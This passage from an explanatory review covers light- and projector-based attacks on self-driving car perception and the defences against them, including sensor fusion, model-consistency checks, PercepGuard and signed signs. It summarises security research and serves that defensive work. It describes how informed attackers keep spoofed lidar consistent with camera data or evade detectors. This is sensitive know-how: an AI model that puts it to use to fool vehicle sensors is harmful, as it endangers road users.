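| Moving vehicle acting on the error | Tesla phantoms, shadow lanes with openpilot, false wall for a small lidar vehicle | How often it would happen in ordinary traffic |

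*Fool the Stoplight* (2025) criticises a study that pointed a laser at a traffic light because it tested only whether software classified the light's colour correctly, not whether the software found the light.

Filming from a moving car is more realistic, but the distance to the sign still matters. The SLAP road test began 18 metres from the stop sign. A car braking at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h needs 16 metres to stop, so at that speed nearly all the frames would be captured too late for the car to stop at the sign. The test car drove slowly enough to stop within 2 metres, so the result is informative about a slow approach but provides little evidence about ordinary city traffic.

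The tests in the last row are the strongest evidence that light can cause a wrong manoeuvre, but they were mostly small demonstrations at low speeds. In most of them, the attack created something false rather than hiding something real. The clearest exception is the lidar vehicle, which also hit an inflatable car after an attack removed that car from the point cloud.

### Evidence of use outside research

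All the attacks described here were experiments by researchers, and most of those on moving vehicles took place on private or closed roads. The Ben-Gurion team knew of no real phantom attacks when it published its first Tesla results, but that is weak evidence about what other people have done, especially since then.

Crash statistics can't settle the question either. Khan and colleagues cite 617 automated-vehicle crashes that companies reported to the US road-safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but the total doesn't separate crashes caused by attacks from those caused by software faults or other drivers' mistakes.

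To identify a light-based attack, an investigator would probably need the camera images or raw lidar data from the seconds before the crash. Even then, a stray reflection or low sun could produce a similar error. Researchers still can't say, for example, whether flashing lights contributed to the crashes of Teslas into parked emergency vehicles.

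## Defences that work across kinds of attack

Many defences work against only one light effect. Cut-off filters block infrared light, pulse fingerprinting rejects foreign lidar pulses, exposure rejection discards images corrupted by a flash, and GhostBusters recognises projected signs. Adversarial training is broader, but it works best against patterns like those in the training data. An attacker can respond to any of these defences by switching to a different effect.

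More general checks ignore how the light reached the sensor and test whether the car's conclusion agrees with other evidence.

| Check | What the car compares | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | Camera, lidar and radar data | Hiding, creating and blinding, for solid objects | Altered signs and traffic lights |
| Two models | Two models' results for the same image | Hiding, altering and creating | Phantoms that look real to both models |
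| Movement | An object's path and its label | Altering, and some creating | Objects the detector never found |
| Maps and signed signs | The sign in view and a trusted record | Hiding, altering and creating, for signs | False or hidden pedestrians and vehicles |

None of these checks works well against attacks that delay processing, because they need the delayed output. A simple timer could detect that processing is taking too long and make the car slow down or warn the driver.

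### Early, middle and late fusion

Early fusion combines raw data. For example, the software can project lidar points onto the camera image, which gives some pixels a distance as well as a colour, and then run one detector on the result.

In middle fusion, separate networks first turn the image and the point cloud into features, which are numbers that describe shapes and textures. Another network then detects objects from both sets of features. Khan and colleagues count this as early fusion and write the combined features as

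*F* = [*φ*<sub>img</sub>(*I*); *φ*<sub>pc</sub>(*T*·*PC*)].

Here *I* is the image, *PC* is the point cloud and *T* converts lidar positions into camera positions. The two *φ* functions extract the features, and the brackets join them into one list.

In late fusion, each sensor's software produces a list of objects, and the car matches the lists. Typically, it projects the lidar's box onto the image and accepts a match if the overlap with the camera's box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, exceeds a threshold. If two boxes of equal size share 60 per cent of their area, this measure is 0.6/1.4, or 43 per cent.

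With early and middle fusion, the car has no separate camera and lidar results to compare. The detector weighs all the data in one calculation, and it was trained on scenes where the sensors nearly always agreed. Strong false evidence from one sensor can therefore outweigh correct evidence from another. This would explain why models that combined thermal and ordinary cameras detected a false pedestrian that appeared only in the thermal image. *AdvMTO* (2026) notes that patches aimed only at the camera can also defeat models that fuse cameras with lidar. According to *Security of Sensor Fusion models under Sensor Physical Attacks* (2024), the underlying problem is that fusion models are built on the assumption that sensor data is intact.

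Late fusion can reveal when sensors' detections differ, but the car still needs a rule for deciding what to do. If it reacts only to objects that both sensors detect, an attacker can hide a real object by fooling either sensor, while reacting to anything either one detects lets an attacker introduce a fake object in the same way. A majority vote among three sensors can prevent both attacks when only one sensor is fooled, provided that all three can normally detect the object.

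### What lidar and radar can check

Lidar can show that a projected pedestrian isn't real, because it measures only flat road there. It can also detect a car that a projected pattern has hidden from the camera, since the pattern doesn't change the car's shape or distance. A missing radar echo is less conclusive evidence that a pedestrian isn't real.

For signs and traffic lights, lidar can at most confirm that there is a board or a signal where the camera reports one. A 30 sign and an 80 sign can be identical metal discs, and a traffic light doesn't change shape when it turns from red to green. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, point out that only a camera can read signs or see the colour of a traffic light.

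A driver-assistance system could check one camera's images against those from other cameras. *AD²* proposes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between images from three cameras with overlapping views and between images from two successive moments. This should work best against a laser pointed at one lens. If a projector changes how a road sign looks, all the cameras record the same altered sign.

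The extra sensors and computing power cost money, and fusion also needs accurate calibration. If the car's estimate of the angle between its camera and lidar is off by 1 degree, the two sensors' positions for an object 50 metres away will differ by almost 90 centimetres, which is more than the width of a pedestrian.

### Attacks that keep the sensors in agreement

An attacker who knows that a system combines camera and lidar data can try to make false lidar data consistent with what the camera detects. A camera measures an object's direction much better than its distance, so a box in the image could correspond to an object anywhere in a pyramid-shaped region called a frustum. Gupta and Passerone describe a "frustum attack" that exploits this. For example, if false lidar points appear 15 metres away in the direction of a real car 40 metres away, they seem to match the camera's detection of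 the car. The attack's developers tested it on five fusion models, which variously combined finished detections, features or tracks.

A size check could catch such a large error, because a car at 15 metres should look about 2.7 times as tall as the same car at 40 metres. To pass the check, the attacker would have to keep the false distance closer to the real one, which would limit the danger.

Agreement between sensors doesn't prove a result is correct, because one physical object can fool several sensors at once. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes 3D-printed objects that evaded every camera-lidar fusion detector tested, and a later attack that used one object against camera, lidar and radar together. These attacks didn't use light.

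Sixteen of the 48 studies in Khan and colleagues' survey propose sensor fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they describe. Only seven studies attack fusion systems, and some of those manipulate just one sensor.

Khan and colleagues also simulated a coordinated attack by pasting a pedestrian into the camera image of a recorded street scene and adding a matching cluster of lidar points. The detector accepted the false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene.

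However, this is weak evidence about fusion. The team calls its detector, PointPillars, a fusion model, but elsewhere in the paper lists it among lidar-only detectors. The team doesn't report a test with only the image or only the point cloud changed, so the false lidar points alone might have been enough. The team also assumed in its simulation that an attacker could produce both kinds of false data with real equipment.

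### Two models for one image

A car with only one camera can still compare two models. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit used an object detector, which draws boxes, and a segmentation model, which marks the exact pixels that belong to each object. Two results match if they have the same label and their areas overlap enough. The paper's consistency score simplifies to

*C* = 2*m*/(*N*<sub>det</sub> + *N*<sub>seg</sub>),

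where *m* is the number of matches and the two *N* values are the numbers of objects each model found. If the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation model finds eight and six match, the score is 12/18, or 0.67. A score below a chosen threshold triggers an alarm.

The team tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 road images and digitally altered versions of them. The best pairs reached an area under the curve of 99.9 per cent, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a lower consistency score than a randomly chosen normal one. The team also calls this a detection rate, but a detection rate depends on the chosen threshold and means little without the matching false-alarm rate.

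Surprisingly, the best pairs were models with similar designs. An attack on one usually damaged the other too, but it produced different false objects in each, so their results no longer matched.

An attacker who knows about the check can try to make both models produce the same wrong result. In one test, this raised the average consistency score to 0.52, compared with 0.91 for normal images and at most 0.10 for attacks on one model. The check still detected the strongest version of this attack with an area under the curve of 0.95, but both models' accuracy fell sharply. The car could therefore detect the attack but could not rely on either model to identify what was on the road.

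The check processed 20 images a second, and the two models took up 350 megabytes. It would add less computation and memory use in a car that already runs both models. The main tests used faint digital changes across the whole image, not light. In a smaller physical test, the check also detected a patch that hid traffic signs. It would probably miss a good phantom, because both models would identify a projected pedestrian as a pedestrian.

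### Movement that fits the label

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's movement fits its label. For example, a pedestrian can't keep pace with a car at 50 km/h, and a stop sign shouldn't move down the road. PercepGuard was too slow to prevent the crash in the DetStorm simulation, but it can catch attacks that don't slow the software down.

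PercepGuard ignores the object's appearance and looks only at the position and size of its box in successive frames. A small neural network updates its memory with each new box:

*g*<sub>*i*</sub> = *R*(*b*<sub>*i*</sub>, *g*<sub>*i*−1</sub>),

where *b*<sub>*i*</sub> is the latest box, *g*<sub>*i*−1</sub> is the memory from the previous frame and *R* is the network's learned update rule. The network then predicts the type of object from this memory. If its answer differs from the detector's label, it raises an alarm.

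On real driving videos, PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5 per cent of normal objects. It caught at least 99.6 per cent of digital attacks that changed a car's label to "person". When the attacker knew about PercepGuard and also tried to make the car's bounding box match a person's in shape and movement, detection fell to 85.7 per cent with the largest patch.

The team then gave the network the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object. In a simulator, this version detected 99.4 per cent of attacks by an informed attacker, but only 72.7 per cent when the attacker could also falsify both speeds. The speed data probably helped, but the tests with and without it used different datasets, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

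A projector that covers much of the scene gives an attacker more ways to move the bounding box. The team simulated a projector that could change everything except the sky. PercepGuard caught only 42.4 per cent of these attacks on the real driving videos, where it had no speed data, and 96.9 per cent in the simulator, where it did.

The researchers also used a monitor or a projector to display images and computed patterns on the back of a moving vehicle. When they analysed the recordings afterwards, PercepGuard detected 43 of the 45 attacks. It missed two false pedestrians because both vehicles were moving at 2 mph (3 km/h), a normal walking speed. They ran the street tests at night because sunlight would have overwhelmed the monitor and projector.

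According to the paper, PercepGuard needs only five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. But the driving videos had five frames per second, so those five frames spanned 0.8 seconds. An object moves much less in 0.17 seconds, which could make its type harder to identify.

PercepGuard did less well in a later test by other researchers. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reported an F1 score of 0.781 for it, in a test that included 147 attacked sequences. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A 99 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false-positive rate would give an F1 of about 0.97 if half the objects were under attack. The paper was promoting a rival defence, which scored between 0.812 and 0.834.

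PercepGuard can catch some false objects, such as a stop sign displayed on the back of a moving truck. A phantom on a fixed wall is harder to catch, because its bounding box moves through the image much as a real sign's would. PercepGuard can't catch attacks that hide an object, because a hidden object has no bounding box to track.

### Adding more physical evidence

*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) also uses an object's texture and its relationship to other objects. If the detector labels a sign as a speed limit but every car stops there, the other drivers' behaviour suggests it is a stop sign. PhySense can use such evidence to correct the label as well as raise an alarm.

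The defence detected and corrected over 99 per cent of misclassified objects. Yu and colleagues also validated it in driving tests with a Tesla Model 3, using printed, displayed and projected patterns. Running it changed the car's path by less than 3 centimetres on average in each direction. They accept that an informed attacker could still defeat it, but only by falsifying several kinds of evidence together.

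*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks an object's component parts. To evade this check, an informed attacker needed changes 30 times as strong as in earlier attacks on trackers. The PercepGuard team estimates that the brightness a projector needs rises in proportion to the strength of the change, and that it also rises with the ambient light and the square of the distance.

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tracks distinctive points in the camera image and uses the car's movement to predict where each should appear next. Large errors suggest that the car's data doesn't match its surroundings. The method also checks for objects that suddenly appear, disappear or change label, so it can address attacks that hide objects as well as those that create or alter them. It takes less than 100 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels less than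 1.4 metres.

Similar checks work for lidar. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) uses motion prediction to verify detected objects. An attacker could respond by moving the false points smoothly from scan to scan, but this would require precise control for longer.

### Maps and signed signs

Maps are one of the few defences against hidden signs, because a car can use them to expect a stop sign even if the camera doesn't detect one. The car can also use a map to detect that an attack has changed a speed limit from 30 to 80. But maps go out of date and often lack temporary signs at roadworks, so a car that always trusts the map may ignore a real temporary limit. If the car instead follows whichever limit is lower, the map's or the camera's, an attacker can't make it speed up but can still make it slow down.

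*MobilBye* proposes a signed QR code that gives a traffic sign's type and coordinates. The road authority would create the signature with a secret key, and cars would verify it with a public one. An attacker couldn't change "30" to "80" in the code without invalidating the signature.

An attacker could still copy a genuine code, so the car has to compare the coordinates in the code with its own position. If false satellite-navigation signals put the car's calculated position on a motorway, the car may accept a copied motorway sign on a residential street. The car could check the satellite position against its wheel speed and recent route, which would make a sudden jump easier to detect.

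The code may also be too small to read from a distance. In the camera used for the GhostStripe tests, a 30-centimetre code 20 metres away would be about 60 pixels tall. A code with enough room for a signature might have about 37 rows of squares, which leaves 1.6 pixels per row, probably too few to read reliably. The car might have to react to a stop sign before it could verify the sign.

Road authorities would also have to replace or modify huge numbers of signs and protect the secret keys. During the changeover, cars would still need to obey signs without signed codes. Even after the changeover, a car that ignored every sign it couldn't verify would be easy to attack, because someone could make it ignore a stop sign by washing out the sign's code with light.

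### Balancing false alarms and missed attacks

Suppose a check has a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 and a car applies it to a million real objects. It will wrongly reject

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100

of them. If the car also encounters ten false objects and the check catches nine, there will be 109 alarms, of which only about 8 per cent are correct. At PercepGuard's false-positive rate of 5 per cent, there would be 50,000 false alarms.

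A stricter alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. If it cut false alarms to ten and caught only five of the ten false objects, a third of the alarms would be correct, but half the attacks would succeed. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit describe the same trade-off for their consistency score. A threshold of 0.75 would flag some normal images, while 0.2 would miss some attacked ones.

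Requiring two alarms in a row should reduce false positives, but a faded sign that looks suspicious in one frame will probably look suspicious in the next, so the improvement would be much smaller than if the errors were independent. With independent errors, the false-positive rate would fall from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, while a 90 per cent detection rate would fall only to 81 per cent. Combining checks that use different evidence, such as lidar and a map, should work better than repeating the same one.

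The acceptable false-alarm rate also depends on what the car does after an alarm. If it ignores the rejected objects, those 100 errors could include pedestrians and stop signs. Man, Muller and colleagues recommend sending a warning to the planner instead. The car could then slow gently or alert the driver, which makes a false alarm less dangerous. Drivers would still learn to ignore the warnings if there were too many.

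### What regulations and standards require

UN Regulation No. 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity and has applied to all new cars sold in the European Union since July 2024. It requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks and assess each vehicle type against a list of threats. The list includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet used to interfere with a gearbox sensor. Carmakers must test their protective measures sufficiently, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a test with lasers, projectors or other lights.

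ISO/SAE 21434 is an engineering standard for managing cybersecurity risk in vehicles. It describes how to identify threats, estimate their likelihood and harm, and decide what to do about them. It doesn't require any particular defence, so a carmaker could judge an attack with light too unlikely to justify a new sensor.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a camera can't cope with low sun. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so flashing lights on a parked police car would fall under ISO 21448, while an attacker's lamp with the same effect on the camera would fall under ISO/SAE 21434. Neither standard prescribes a light-attack test, but a carmaker could use much of the same test equipment to study both problems.
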